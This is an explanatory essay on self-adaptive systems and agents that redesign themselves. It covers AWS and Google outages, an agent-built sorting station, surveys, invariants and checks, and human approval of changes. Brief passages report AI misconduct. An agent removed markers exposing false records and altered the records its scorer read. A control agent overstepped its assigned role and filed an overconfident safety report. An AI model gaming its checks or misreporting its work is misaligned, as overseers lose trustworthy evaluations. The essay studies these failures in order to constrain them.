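Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs a database called DynamoDB that many of its other services depend on. To reach DynamoDB, a program looks up the database's name in DNS, the internet's address directory. DNS returns the addresses of load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines. Each region has hundreds of thousands of DNS records that must stay current as machines join or fail, so AWS updates them automatically.

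AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a planner that monitors load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the ones to use and how much traffic each should get. Three enactors put the plans into effect, working independently so that the others can carry on if one fails.

Late in the evening of 19 October 2025, the components in the Northern Virginia region took these steps:

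1. One enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, which was true. It then began to update the addresses, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the planner wrote many newer plans. A second enactor picked up the newest and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. The second enactor started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
4. The first enactor reached the database's main regional address and replaced the newest plan with its own old one. It did not repeat its check.
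5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. This removed every address for the regional database.

The first enactor acted on a comparison that was no longer true. The clean-up assumed that a plan many versions old could not be in use, but nobody had enforced this. Each rule was reasonable alone, and the damage came from the order in which the components acted. If both enactors had stopped that evening, the last good plan would have stayed in force, so the change was worse than leaving the system alone.

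The components also could not repair the error, because deleting the active plan left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented any enactor from applying a later plan. Engineers took 50 minutes to identify the DNS records as the cause of the failure and had restored all of them by 2:25 a.m., just over two and a half hours after it began.

### How the damage spread

Other automated systems then turned a database failure of about three hours into an outage of more than 14 hours. The first was the software that manages the physical servers that host customers' virtual ones. Each physical server needs a "lease" from a manager program, which renews it every few minutes through a check that depends on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases gradually expired. When it recovered, the managers had so many leases to renew at once that attempts timed out, and each failure added another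 attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited incoming work and restarted some managers to clear their queues.

The delays then caused false failures in the health checks on load balancers and the machines behind them. New virtual servers were coming into service before their network connections were ready, so they failed their checks. The checking system removed working equipment from DNS, then put it back when the next check succeeded. This extra activity overloaded the checking system, which delayed more checks and triggered an automatic switch away from whole groups of machines. Some applications no longer had enough capacity for their traffic. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic switching, and the healthy machines returned to service.

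The table gives the main periods of disruption in Pacific time.

| Service | Disruption | How people ended it |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. | Restored the address records by hand |
| New virtual servers | 11:48 p.m. to 1:50 p.m. | Limited requests, restarted managers and reduced a backlog of network updates |
| Network load balancers | 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. | Turned off automatic switching |
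| Redshift, a data-analysis service | 11:47 p.m. to 4:05 a.m. on 21 October | Stopped the queue of replacements from growing, then restored the affected groups of servers |

Redshift's long delay also came from an attempted repair. Its software tried to replace servers whose login credentials had expired, but no new servers were available, so the affected groups of servers were stuck halfway through the change and could not answer queries. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal, which is not an Amazon service, was also down for hours.

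Afterwards, AWS disabled the planner and enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. AWS still calls automation crucial for keeping the DNS records up to date. Although people can repair one record by hand, they could hardly maintain hundreds of thousands that way.

### The Google outage of December 2020

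Google's outage began with a wrong measurement of storage use. Its User ID Service holds a unique identifier for every Google account and handles the credentials that keep people logged in. In October 2020, engineers moving to a new storage allocation system registered the service with it but left parts of the old system in place. Those parts reported that the service was using no storage.

The error did no harm at first, because a grace period delayed any reduction. The period ended on 14 December, at least six weeks after the mistake. According to Google's report, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week’s outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020), the quota system then cut the service's storage allowance, and the account database could no longer save changes. Most of the data it returned soon became outdated. For security reasons, the User ID Service rejects requests when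 it detects outdated data, so it could no longer confirm users' identities. Gmail, YouTube and many other services became unavailable to people who needed to log in.

Google had safety checks against unintended quota changes, but they did not cover the case of zero reported load for a single service. A person who saw that figure for a service used by everyone with a Google account would probably have questioned it. The quota system accepted it because zero was a valid number and the proper response to low usage was a smaller quota.

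Google's preliminary statement, preserved in IsDown's *Google Cloud Infrastructure Components Incident #20013* (2020), put the outage at 50 minutes. The later report, quoted in The Interface's *Here is what caused the Google outage last week* (2020), put it at 47 minutes, from 3:46 to 4:33 a.m. Pacific time. As at AWS, people had to switch automation off to restore service. According to IT World Canada's *The great 2020 Gmail outage* (2020), engineers first disabled the quota system in one data centre. This quickly helped, so five minutes later they disabled it everywhere, and most services returned to normal within six minutes.

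Two Google engineers, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), describe a very similar failure in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* and date it to 2021. It involved a "rightsizer", a program that reduces a service's quota if the service consistently uses less than it has. The rightsizer received a figure far below a critical service's real usage and calculated a new quota from it. The system held the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could object, but it never notified anyone. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage.

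Google's engineers had paid close attention to the rule for adjusting quotas, but they understood less about how several data collectors and complicated calculations produced the usage figure. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that this imbalance is common in the systems they have analysed. They also argue that the dangerous period starts when the wrong figure arrives, rather than when customers notice an outage, which would mean the engineers had weeks to prevent this one.

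Wrong or outdated information contributed to two incidents at Google in 2025. In June, according to Google's initial analysis in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, an invalid automated quota update spread around the world and made Google's systems reject requests from customers' programs. Engineers bypassed the quota check, and most regions recovered within two hours. A month later, a disconnected device cut part of Google's network off from the software that controls it. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* reproduces Google's explanation that the network kept running, as designed, but its record of its own layout became outdated when the layout changed. Data went missing until engineers moved services elsewhere and restored the connection.

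### Changes to settings rather than designs

The components in these outages changed addresses, capacity and storage allowances, but none rewrote its code, adopted a new goal or changed how it makes decisions. They were limited to a narrow set of actions that people had programmed. The cases are therefore good evidence that a self-managing system can act on incorrect information about itself or apply a change at the wrong moment. They provide no evidence on whether an agent that edits its own program will gradually lose abilities or safeguards.

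It is unclear whether agents with more freedom would make these errors more or less often. A language-model agent might recognize that a usage of zero is absurd, while a fixed rule would catch this only if someone had anticipated it. But the agent would need the same measurements, and several agents changing a shared system would still have to coordinate their timing.

Both outages damaged the means of repair, a risk shared by any agent that can edit its own redesign procedure. AWS's enactors could not apply a correct plan after the deletion. At Google, the login failure also affected internal tools, which made troubleshooting harder and delayed public announcements.

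### Agents that build an industrial control system

*AI-Native Industrial Control Systems*, a case study from November 2026, comes closer to redesign. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the Moltbook experiment, had language-model agents write and revise the program that runs a small sorting station. The station has a conveyor belt, a robot arm, a camera and two sensors that detect passing objects. One agent is responsible for the robot, one for the camera, and a third, the controller agent, for the whole system. All three ran in OpenClaw and used the model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

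The agents write an ordinary program, test it and install it on a small computer. The program then controls the robot by fixed rules, without the agents' involvement. If the task changes, the agents revise the program.

In the first trial, the controller and robot agents wrote a program for the station to put blocks into storage places in order, whatever their colour. In the second, the camera agent joined them and added image recognition so that the station could sort by shape or colour. The agents then revised the program so that the robot would pick up only cubes and let everything else pass. The robot carried out each version of the task, which shows that agents can redesign a working physical system. The setup records also show four kinds of difficulty.

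**Division of work.** The controller agent's instructions assigned all robot work to the robot agent, but the controller wrote the robot's motion code itself and handed the work over only after an explicit reminder. In the second trial, the robot agent had not received the robot's identifier from the configuration and chose its own, which a later handover corrected. The written division of roles did not ensure that agents followed it or had the information they needed.

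Messages from the sensors arrived with errors, and the controller agent suspected that the communication settings were wrong. After an outside request prompted it to inspect the raw data, it found that its own code read only five bytes of a six-byte reply, and it fixed the code. The agents solved another fault on their own. Two programs had been using different values to report the same status.

**Unexplained changes.** In the first version with a camera, the program kept checking the sensors while the robot moved. In the version that picked up only cubes, it waited for the robot to finish. Between the two trials, the handling of a full storage place also moved to a different part of the program. The records contain no reason for either change. A maintainer would not know whether the task required the new design or the agents had just written it differently.

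The program could not check the sensors while it analysed an image. An agent's report concluded that this was safe because the program had already told the conveyor to stop. The agent was right about the order of the commands, but it did not account for the time a conveyor takes to stop. If that time is half a second and the analysis takes two seconds, a small object could pass a sensor before the conveyor stops, and the program would never register it.

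The last difficulty matters most for unsupervised redesign, because a later agent, or a person in a hurry, might accept the report as proof. The study records a claim that went beyond the evidence, but no such missed object.

Liu and colleagues set out to show that the approach is feasible, and their evidence supports only that claim. They used one workstation, reported no success rate over repeated attempts and did not compare the results with a control engineer's. The amount of human guidance is also uncertain. The operator communicated with the agents through ChatGPT, which wrote follow-up requests and consulted the operator when it needed more information. Some of the helpful prompts may therefore have come from ChatGPT rather than the operator.

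### What practitioners report

Surveys also cover systems that have never caused a public failure. For *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (2022), Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues invited 355 software practitioners to take part in a survey between November 2020 and July 2022. They received 184 valid responses, 100 of them from people who had worked with self-adaptive systems.

These 100 people mainly used self-adaptation to improve performance, automate tasks and handle changes in the system's environment. Their most common business reasons were satisfying users and reducing costs, followed by reducing risk. One respondent described a system that replaces a failed machine automatically, and another said their infrastructure was too large to run any other way.

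Most of the systems made modest changes. The respondents described 33 cases of automatic scaling, which adds or removes computing capacity, and 28 of automatic tuning, but only 11 of automated reconfiguration. These systems are therefore much more like those at Amazon and Google than like an agent that rewrites its own harness.

People usually remained involved. Asked about most of the self-adaptive systems in their organisation, 19 respondents said the systems were fully automated, 31 said partly automated and 47 said a mixture of the two. Of the other three, two reported no automation and one answered "fully-automated till first incident". In one mining company, the software recommends changes, but an engineer must approve them before plant staff act on them.

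An earlier report on the same survey, *Preliminary Results of a Survey on the Use of Self-Adaptation in Industry* (2022), found that a majority of practitioners had run into difficulties, some technical and others related to people and working procedures. It also found that practitioners paid more attention to costs and resources than academic researchers did. This focus could affect which wrong redesigns firms notice, since a change that saves money but slightly lowers quality may look like a success.

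For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied language-model agents between April and November 2025. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described a system in full or trial use. Practitioners' main motives were again practical, with 80 per cent wanting to increase productivity and 72 per cent wanting to save hours of human work. Only 12 per cent mentioned reducing risk.

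These firms gave their agents little autonomy. In 68 per cent of the systems, an agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 per cent relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. People also did most of the design work, as 79 per cent of the systems used prompts written by hand. Some teams introduced agents inside their own company first, where errors had less serious consequences and staff could watch the agents more closely.

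The developers' greatest problem was getting agents to behave correctly every time. One cause was model upgrades. Prompts and control code often depend on how a particular model behaves, so a newer model can break them. One team kept running old models alongside new ones for this reason. People chose these upgrades, but an agent that replaced its own model would face the same risk.

Neither survey measures how often self-modification fails. Both teams recruited many participants through their own professional contacts, and Pan and colleagues caution against reading their percentages as fixed estimates for the whole industry. The firms that agreed to take part may also have had better results than those that declined. The newer data are from 2025, and companies may have given agents more freedom since then. But the surveys help explain why there are few public examples of self-redesign going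 wrong in industry, since few of the firms seem to have allowed it at the time.

### Why published failures can mislead

Companies publish their failures selectively. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an incident has a broad and significant effect on customers. It has no similar reason to report the many times its software moved traffic away from a broken machine without anyone noticing.

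A list of outages cannot show whether people or software make safer changes. Suppose a company's software makes a million changes a year, its engineers make 10,000, and each group causes one major outage. The published record would show one outage for each group, although a change by an engineer was 100 times as likely to cause one. A fair comparison would also have to account for the harm each outage did, because software can apply a mistake everywhere within minutes.

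Human changes also cause serious outages. In the same week as Google's login failure, a faulty code change made Gmail reject messages to some addresses as if they did not exist. The Gmail problem lasted a combined six hours and 41 minutes over two days, according to IT World Canada. That was more than eight times as long as the login failure, though it affected far fewer services. After another incident, Google Cloud withdrew the internal tool that had triggered the problem and fully automated the task, judging more automation to be safer in that case.

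The division between human and automated error is doubtful. At Google, people left part of the old quota system in place during a migration and wrote a safety check that ignored zero, and the software then made the harmful cut. Falzone and Treynor Sloss point out that calling any one event in such a chain the root cause is subjective. The same failure can be blamed on automation for making the cut or on people for how they handled the migration.

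Incident reports also leave out what would have happened without the adaptation. On 20 October 2026, a power failure hit a data centre in Britain, and customers' work moved to other sites. Google Cloud reports that the move slowed services and caused errors across the wider region. It spread some of the harm, but without it the affected work would have stayed offline until the power returned. Moving the work may well have been the right decision, even though the report lists it as a cause of errors.

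Other omissions make self-managing systems look better than they are. A redesign that makes a service 3 per cent slower, or removes a function that few people use, is unlikely to be serious enough for a public report. The harmful first rule in Hudson and Denzinger's delivery fleet could have gone unnoticed in the same way. Outages reveal sudden, widespread failures, but many of the losses in the experiments on language-model agents were small or confined to particular tasks. To find such losses in a deployed system, its operator would have to check after each change that the system could still do what it did before.

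## Limiting what agents may change

Operators can check a system after each change, and designers can rule out some harmful changes in advance. Designers may set conditions that every design has to meet, specify how parts fit together, allow changes only at safe moments, or prevent agents from changing certain parts. The capacity limit in the Two-Gate rule similarly restricts agents that learn. Any such limit also rules out some good designs, so its value depends on how much harm and how much useful adaptation it prevents.

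### An observer, a controller and an invariant

Organic Computing, an initiative in systems engineering, gives technical systems more autonomy so that users, administrators and developers have less complexity to handle (Tomforde, Sick and Müller-Schloer, 2017, *Organic Computing in the Spotlight*). But components that organise themselves can produce behaviour nobody expected. *Towards a generic observer/controller architecture for organic computing* (Richter, Mnif and colleagues, 2006) therefore proposes adding an observer and a controller above the working components. The observer monitors the components, and the controller intervenes if their joint behaviour goes wrong. A system can have one such pair, several layers of them, or a pair for every agent.

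The controller needs a criterion for what counts as wrong. In the Restore Invariant Approach, which Guedemann, Nafz and colleagues presented in 2008, designers write an invariant, a condition that must hold in every allowed state of the system. The controller intervenes only when a fault breaks the invariant, and then searches for a new configuration that restores it.

Nafz, Steghöfer and colleagues (2013), in *Formal modeling and verification of self-\*, systems based on observer/controller-architectures*, apply this to a factory cell with three robots. Each workpiece needs a hole drilled, a screw inserted and the screw tightened. Every robot owns tools for all three jobs but is assigned only one of them. The invariant has two parts:

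- For every tool that the workpieces need, some robot is assigned that tool.
- Every robot's assigned tool is in working order.

Suppose robot 1 drills, robot 2 inserts and robot 3 tightens, and then robot 1's drill breaks. The second part of the invariant no longer holds, and the cell goes through these steps:

1. The observer detects the violation.
2. The controller tells the robots to stop.
3. A search program proposes a new assignment.
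4. A separate program, the result checker, tests the proposal against the invariant.
5. If the proposal passes, the robots take on their new tools and resume work.

If the search program proposes that robot 1 insert screws while the others carry on as before, the checker rejects the change because no robot would drill. It accepts a proposal that robots 1 and 2 trade jobs.

With one tool per robot, there are 27 possible assignments. Six of them satisfy the invariant when everything works, and each broken drill reduces that number.

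| Robots with a broken drill | Assignments that satisfy the invariant |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Robot 1 | 4 |
| Robots 1 and 2 | 2 |
| All three | 0 |

### What the invariant guarantees

The search program may use a genetic algorithm or a learning method, either of which can produce invalid answers. Nafz and colleagues prove that the result checker works correctly, rather than the search program. The checker is usually much simpler. Engineers can then use an unreliable search program, or switch to another one while the cell is running, without letting an invalid assignment reach the robots.

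The proof also depends on who may change what:

| Information | Example in the cell | Who or what may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The tool assigned to a robot | The controller, and only after the robots have stopped |
| Internal data | A robot's identifier | The robot itself |
| Condition of the equipment | Which tools work | The environment, through breakage or repair |

Each component guarantees certain behaviour as long as the others behave as it assumes. If these assumptions and guarantees are compatible, one proof for each type of robot covers any finite number of robots, including robots that join or leave while the cell is running.

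This guarantees that every workpiece gets its treatment in the right order and that none leaves the cell unfinished, but it does not guarantee that production will resume. In *Constraining self-organisation through corridors of correct behaviour*, Nafz, Seebach and colleagues (2011) require of the controller, roughly, that whenever the invariant fails, either it will eventually hold again or there is no solution. The strength of this requirement depends on what "no solution" means. If it means only that the search program found nothing, a program that always stops without finding a solution would meet the requirement.

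The guarantee also assumes that the observer has correct information. If a sensor reports a broken drill as working, the invariant appears to hold and nobody intervenes. A permitted state may also be bad. In the example of ten agents and two servers, the condition that every job is on exactly one server would hold even while the agents switched endlessly. A result checker can also score how good a configuration is, but designers then face the difficulties of measuring quality.

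The 2011 paper describes a version without a central controller. An agent that loses a capability forms a temporary group with its neighbours and keeps adding members until the group can do all the affected work. In one example, agent 3 can no longer do its job, so it recruits agent 2, which cannot do the job either, and then agent 4, which can. Agents 3 and 4 divide their jobs differently, while agents 2 and 5 keep theirs but exchange goods with different partners. The rest of the system keeps working. Nafz and colleagues report that such a local repair provably restores the invariant for the whole system, as long as nothing fails elsewhere in the meantime. If the nearest agent with the missing capability is far away, the group becomes large and the repair more complicated.

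### Adaptivity as a guaranteed return

An invariant specifies which states are acceptable, but designers also need to know whether the agents can return to one. *Designing adaptive systems using teleo-reactive agents*, by Smith, Sanders and Winter, defines an adaptive system by this ability to return. It builds on 1974 work by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra on networks in which exactly one token should circulate. His algorithms were self-stabilising, so a network could start with any number of tokens and would still end up with one. He called the states in which a system behaves as intended "legitimate".

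Smith and colleagues call a system adaptive to a particular disturbance if it meets three conditions:

- Its own actions never take it from a legitimate state to an illegitimate one.
- After the disturbance, it always reaches a legitimate state in a finite number of actions, as long as the disturbance does not happen again.
- It has some way to recover that does not depend on outside repair.

Their simplest example is a program that uses one of two servers. If its server fails while the program is idle, the program recovers in one action by switching to the other server. If the server fails while the program is waiting for a reply, the program cannot switch and waits forever. The program is therefore adaptive to the first failure but not the second. A time limit on waiting would fix this.

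The definition proved useful when Smith and colleagues designed a robot cell like the one above. In their first draft, a robot had no way to give up a role. In the second, a robot with a broken drill could give up drilling, but drilling was then the only free role and the robot could not take it. The third draft lets another robot help. If all three robots are at work when robot 1's drill breaks, recovery takes four actions:

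1. Robot 1 gives up drilling.
2. Robot 1 signals that it cannot do the only free job.
3. Robot 2 takes over drilling and gives up inserting.
4. Robot 1 takes over inserting.

With n robots, recovery takes at most n + 3 actions. For three robots, the worst case is six actions, which occurs when the drill breaks before the other two robots have chosen their roles. The count is useful for comparing designs described at the same level of detail, but it does not show how many seconds recovery takes.

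The analysis exposed a dead end in each of the two faulty drafts before anyone built the cell. However, the result covers only the case where one robot loses one capability. Smith and colleagues note that a robot with several broken tools would need a more detailed signal. If a robot failed completely, the others would have to take on more than one role, which would be slow because they would have to change tools. An invariant that allows each robot only one tool rules this out, so two healthy robots would stand idle even though they could have kept production going at a lower rate.

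### Components that declare what they need

The robots choose among a few known tools. When a redesign replaces pieces of software, designers also need a way to tell which pieces fit together. *Structuring agents for adaptation* proposes building agents from components with explicit requirements. Each component lists the types of data it takes in and produces. It may also have slots for other components, each with a description of what belongs there. Further descriptions cover the required order of tasks and the meaning of the terms components use.

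The paper's example is an agent that ranks web pages by how often they contain a search term. Its owner wants a better service for websites where she is a preferred client. An outside program, the agent factory, finds a replacement component that can also search for synonyms. It reuses two of the old components in the new one's slots, puts a component with a synonym database into a third slot, and adds another component to choose the level of service. The agent still works in the same overall order, collecting requests, picking one, carrying it out and removing it from the list.

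Declared dependencies prevent the factory from connecting parts whose descriptions do not match, but they do not prove that the parts behave correctly. A component that returns poor synonyms in the right format would still be accepted. The method also assumes that people have divided the agent into reusable parts, described each part both in general terms and as working code, and labelled the parts accurately. If two components depend on the same file and their descriptions do not mention it, the factory would not detect the shared dependency.

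*Structuring agents for adaptation* limits redesign to what the component libraries can supply, which makes agents less adaptable. A language model could write a missing component, but someone or something would then have to describe it correctly. An agent that writes both the code and its description could make the same mistake in both.

### Organisations written in symbols

A language-model agent is hard to describe in this way because its behaviour can vary between runs. The Lamas project instead describes the organisation around the agents. *LAMAS*, published by Dellen, Köhler-Bußmeier and colleagues in August 2026, separates each position in an organisation from whoever fills it.

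A position agent represents a position's rights and duties and monitors whether they are respected. A member agent does the work and may be a language model, a conventional program or a person. In a marketplace, for example, the positions could be provider and bidder, with an auction protocol governing how they interact. Each bidder uses its own method to decide what to offer, and the organisation can replace one bidder with another without changing the position.

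In Lamas, position agents coordinate the steps of the work, so a separate program is responsible for upholding the division of roles. This addresses a problem that appeared in the sorting station, where the roles were divided only by written instructions to a language model, and the controller agent did the robot agent's work despite them.

Lamas distinguishes ordinary protocols, which act on the environment or the agents' own states, from "second-order" protocols, which modify the organisation's rules. Agents carry out both in the same coordinated way. A second-order protocol might change the conditions that trigger a reorganisation, the measures of performance or the interaction protocols. The system also compares its activity logs with the intended design, which could reveal that the organisation no longer works as documented.

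Dellen and colleagues present an architecture without test results, so it is unclear how reliably the position agents would restrain a language model. Second-order protocols also make the restriction less firm. If agents can rewrite the rules that limit them, the organisation's safety depends on who may start such a protocol and which rules it cannot change.

### Safe moments for change

Even a correct new component can do damage if it is installed at the wrong moment. Suppose a component counts the requests it is currently handling, adding one when a request begins and subtracting one when it ends. If a new version replaces it halfway through a request and starts counting from zero, the count falls to −1 when the request ends. Neither version could reach −1 on its own, so testing each separately would not show how the program behaves at that value.

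A common solution is to wait for a quiescent state, an idea from the computer scientists Jeff Kramer and Jeff Magee. In this state, a component's data are consistent and it does nothing that could disrupt the change. In the counting example, the component would finish its current requests and accept no new ones until the replacement was in place. Later researchers proposed a weaker condition called tranquility, which allows a component to remain part of an unfinished interaction once it has stopped processing requests.

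Waiting causes delays, although often only the affected parts of a system have to pause, and these are not always easy to identify. What counts as quiet also depends on the application. The factory robots stop completely, but Nafz and colleagues also describe a group of small power plants that cannot simply switch off and instead follow their old schedule until a new one is ready.

The method works only if the quiet moment comes. The program that waits forever for a reply from a failed server would never finish its interaction, so any replacement that had to wait for it would never happen. Waiting could also block changes in Amazon's DNS system. Making the second enactor wait for the first would have prevented the overlap that led to the outage, but one stuck enactor could then have held up every later plan, which is the problem that independent enactors avoid.

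The rules of the programming language Dana make it very difficult to write a component that is unsafe to replace while the program is running. To replace one, the system loads the new component, transfers any necessary data from the old one and then unloads the old one. It can make tens of replacements in under a second. In one experiment, researchers gave a web server interchangeable components, such as different methods of storing and compressing pages. The components could form 42 designs, and the server learned which worked best for the current traffic.

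Dana protects the switch from one design to another, but it does not ensure that the new design is good. Users may get slower service while the server searches for the best combination. The interchangeable components must also do the same job and pass the same tests, which excludes a redesign that changes the system's purpose. Because mainstream languages lack these rules, engineers would have to rewrite existing software to benefit from them.

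### Parts that agents may not edit

Some changes are dangerous whenever they are made, such as a change to the program that judges whether later changes are acceptable. In the factory cell, the controller may change the robots' assignments but not the invariant or the result checker. Designers of language-model agents could similarly protect the scoring program, permission checks, activity logs and the controls people use to stop the agent or restore an earlier version.

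Written prohibitions are not enough, because agents can ignore them. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent did so when it removed the markers that exposed false records. Protection is stronger if the agent has no write access to the relevant files, or if the check runs on a computer the agent cannot reach. Even then, an agent that cannot edit its scoring program may be able to alter the records the program reads, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent did.

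The rules for changing rules need the same attention. In the game of Nomic, players move by changing the rules of the game. In *Reasoning and Reflection in the Game of Nomic*, Holland, Pitt and colleagues (2013) built Nomic-playing agents to investigate the idea that any system with changeable rules can end up with rules that are paradoxical, contradictory or incomplete. The agents could predict what a proposed rule would do and decide whether it served their interests, but the work was preliminary and did not fully test the idea.

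Agents can trap themselves by changing their own voting rule. Suppose five agents decide by majority vote, and three of them pass a rule that every later change needs all five votes. Any one agent can then block every change, including a return to majority voting. Designers can prevent this by not letting the agents change the voting rule. But if the fixed rule turns out to be bad, the agents cannot repair it, so someone outside the group must have the authority to do so.

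Protecting parts of a design may limit improvement less than one might expect. With Xiaobo Wang and colleagues' revised redesign method, agents that could change only the outer layers of Codex gained more reliability on the banking tasks than agents that could edit all of MiniSWE's source code. They gained less on the coding tasks. These results are only suggestive, because the two harnesses differed in many other ways and each redesign ran once.

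### When a person has to approve

Agents may make some changes freely, some only with a person's consent, and some never. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of change, which could help separate the first group from the second. An "adaptation" deals with a problem in one case, such as a single late delivery, without changing the general procedure. An "evolution" changes the procedure for all future cases. The paper leaves open exactly when a person should validate a change, but one plausible rule is to let agents adapt on their own and require approval before they change the procedure.

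Reviewing only permanent changes would greatly reduce the work. Suppose agents make 200 changes a day and a careful review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing every change would take 50 hours a day, more than six people could do in eight-hour shifts. If only one change in 20 is permanent, the reviews would take two and a half hours. This works only if temporary changes disappear. An agent that stores what it learns in many places, as OpenClaw does, could easily carry a one-off exception into later cases.

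Approval is often too slow for urgent repairs. A data centre under attack cannot wait an hour for an engineer to confirm a new assignment, though a factory may be able to. People can instead approve limits in advance and let agents act within them, as in the Restore Invariant Approach. Calvanese and colleagues suggest another option, in which an agent hands a decision to a person only when its confidence falls below a threshold. This does not catch mistakes that the agent makes confidently.

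Reviewers may also start to approve changes out of habit. If one proposal in 500 is harmful, a person who approves everything is right 99.8 per cent of the time. At ten proposals a day, a harmful one appears about once every 50 working days, so the reviewer gets little practice at spotting them and little warning that their attention has slipped. Treating silence as approval is an even weaker safeguard, because people can't object to changes they don't know about, as happened with the harmful cut by Google's rightsizer.

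One reply is to give reviewers fewer decisions and better evidence. Calvanese and colleagues propose that agents justify their changes or show simulations of the expected results. A justification can mislead, as the sorting-station agent's report about its conveyor shows, so a reviewer needs evidence not written by the agent. Human review can be very good if people give it enough attention. The expert reviewers of Linux, Python and similar projects found many faults that agents missed, but few companies could afford 15 reviewers for every change to a harness.

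### Whether designers can foresee the right limits

All these methods require people to decide in advance what agents may do, which seems at odds with the purpose of self-adaptation. Emmanuelle Anceaume and colleagues raised a version of this objection in 2010, arguing that identifying a system's legitimate states may be impractical and that a network whose members constantly change may never settle into one. Smith and colleagues reply that this applies only to descriptions that ignore change. Their own definition includes the state of the environment, so the set of legitimate states can change with it. They concede that people may not be able to specify the best states in practice. Their reply shows that designers can express a suitable limit, though designers may still fail to think of it.

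A stronger reply is that designers can forbid a bad outcome without foreseeing how it would happen. Hardly anyone could have predicted the sequence of delays and deletions that removed the addresses of Amazon's database. But the rule that the database must always have at least one address is short and obvious, and enforcing it would have prevented the final deletion. Writing such a rule is much easier than listing every acceptable configuration of a large system.

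Even simple conditions can have gaps, as Google's quota checks did for zero usage. A condition may also be too strict, like the rule of one tool per robot. Calvanese and colleagues warn that overly rigid limits reduce agents' ability to adapt, and one of their examples suggests how to avoid this. A university could require an agent to reject a late assignment by looking up the student, recording the details and then sending an email. Or it could only forbid the agent to delete a rejected assignment without telling the student. The prohibition protects the student and lets the agent choose the order of the steps, but does not ensure that anyone records the details.

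People tend to notice when a limit is too strict, because the system stops or reports that it found no solution, but they may not notice that a limit is too loose until it allows some harm. Designers who are unsure can therefore start with strict limits and relax them as they learn which useful changes the limits block. This works for a factory cell that can safely stand still for an hour, but it is riskier for a power network, where a controller that rejects every available change could cause a blackout.

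## Testing a redesign before keeping it

Instead of listing in advance what agents may change, designers can let agents propose changes freely and keep only those that evidence supports. The checks follow one another in this order:

1. **Forecast.** A model of the system estimates what the change would do.
2. **Trial.** The changed system runs on test cases or on a small share of the real work.
3. **Admission.** A gate decides whether the change becomes permanent.
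4. **Monitoring.** People or programs compare later results with what the system did before.
5. **Withdrawal.** The system goes back to the earlier design if the change proves harmful.

Forecasting the effects of a redesign takes few resources and does no harm, but it relies on assumptions. Monitoring the system after the change provides evidence from real work, although the redesign may already have done damage by then.

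### An organisation that simulates itself

Sonar, like Lamas, separates the positions in an organisation from the agents that fill them. In *Petri Nets as Run-Time Models for Self-Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems*, Capra, Köhler-Bußmeier and colleagues describe how a Sonar organisation decides whether to change itself. During planning, it simulates a digital twin, a simplified copy of the whole system, including the control loop. The twin has to run much faster than the original, so it replaces the agents' reasoning with probabilities.

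The agents evaluate a change by counting the steps needed to carry it out and predicting its effect on each performance indicator, such as production time or energy use. If no indicator gets worse, they accept the change. If some improve and others decline, they negotiate, for example by agreeing on a price for each indicator. The calculation assumes that teams working at the same time do not interfere with one another, which was not true of Hudson and Denzinger's delivery vehicles.

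Köhler-Bußmeier and Capra, in *Modelling and Simulation of Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems with Stochastic Nets-within-Nets*, tried this on a small game. Two agents each choose action *a* or *b* and earn nothing unless their choices match. If both choose *a*, the first agent earns 3 and the second earns 1. If both choose *b*, the rewards are reversed. Without coordination, each agent picks its favourite 75 per cent of the time, so their choices match in 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5 per cent of rounds. The organisation can raise this by removing one of the second agent's options. The "price of anarchy" in the table is the best possible joint reward, 4, divided by the average joint reward.

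| Design | Choices match | Average joint reward | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents choose freely | 37.5% | 1.5 | 2.67 |
| Second agent always chooses *a* | 75% | 3 | 1.33 |
| Second agent always chooses *b* | 25% | 1 | 4 |

The two changes look almost identical and require the same resources, but one halves the price of anarchy and the other raises it. An organisation that knew only that it needed more coordination could easily pick the wrong one.

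Köhler-Bußmeier and Capra simulated 100 rounds before the first change and 100 after it. The choices matched in 38 rounds before the change and 78 afterward, close to the expected 37.5 and 75. They ran the simulation only once, but chance easily explains differences this small. Because the expected values come from the same probabilities as the simulation, the agreement shows only that the program calculates correctly and does not test whether it predicts what real agents would do.

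The forecast also assumes that the first agent keeps choosing *a* 75 per cent of the time after the second agent's choice is fixed. An agent that learns would soon copy the fixed choice, because a mismatch earns nothing. Either change would then lead to the full joint reward of 4. The organisation would have rejected the second change because of a loss that would have lasted only until the first agent adjusted.

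### When the forecast's settings are guesses

Köhler-Bußmeier and Rölke, in *Design and Run-Time Analysis of Self-Adaption for Multi-Agent Organisations*, studied three settings of the twin: how binding the organisation's rules are, how readily agents adopt its preferences as their own (its "transparency"), and how fast agents learn from results. The first setting, *c*, lies between 0 and 1 and determines how an agent acts:

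chance of an action = *c* × organisation's preference + (1 − *c*) × agent's preference.

In the hardest scenario, two agents produce two goods, and demand changes every 500 steps. In every second period, the first good should make up 20 per cent of production, but an outdated rule sets its share at zero. The table shows the total loss over eight periods for agents that learn slowly.

| How binding the rules are (*c*) | Low transparency (0.0001) | High transparency (0.1) |
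|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,330 | 7,687 |
| 0.5 | 882 | 8,813 |
| 0.6 | 175 | 8,813 |
| 0.7 | 278 | 9,071 |
| 0.9 | 4,767 | 9,858 |

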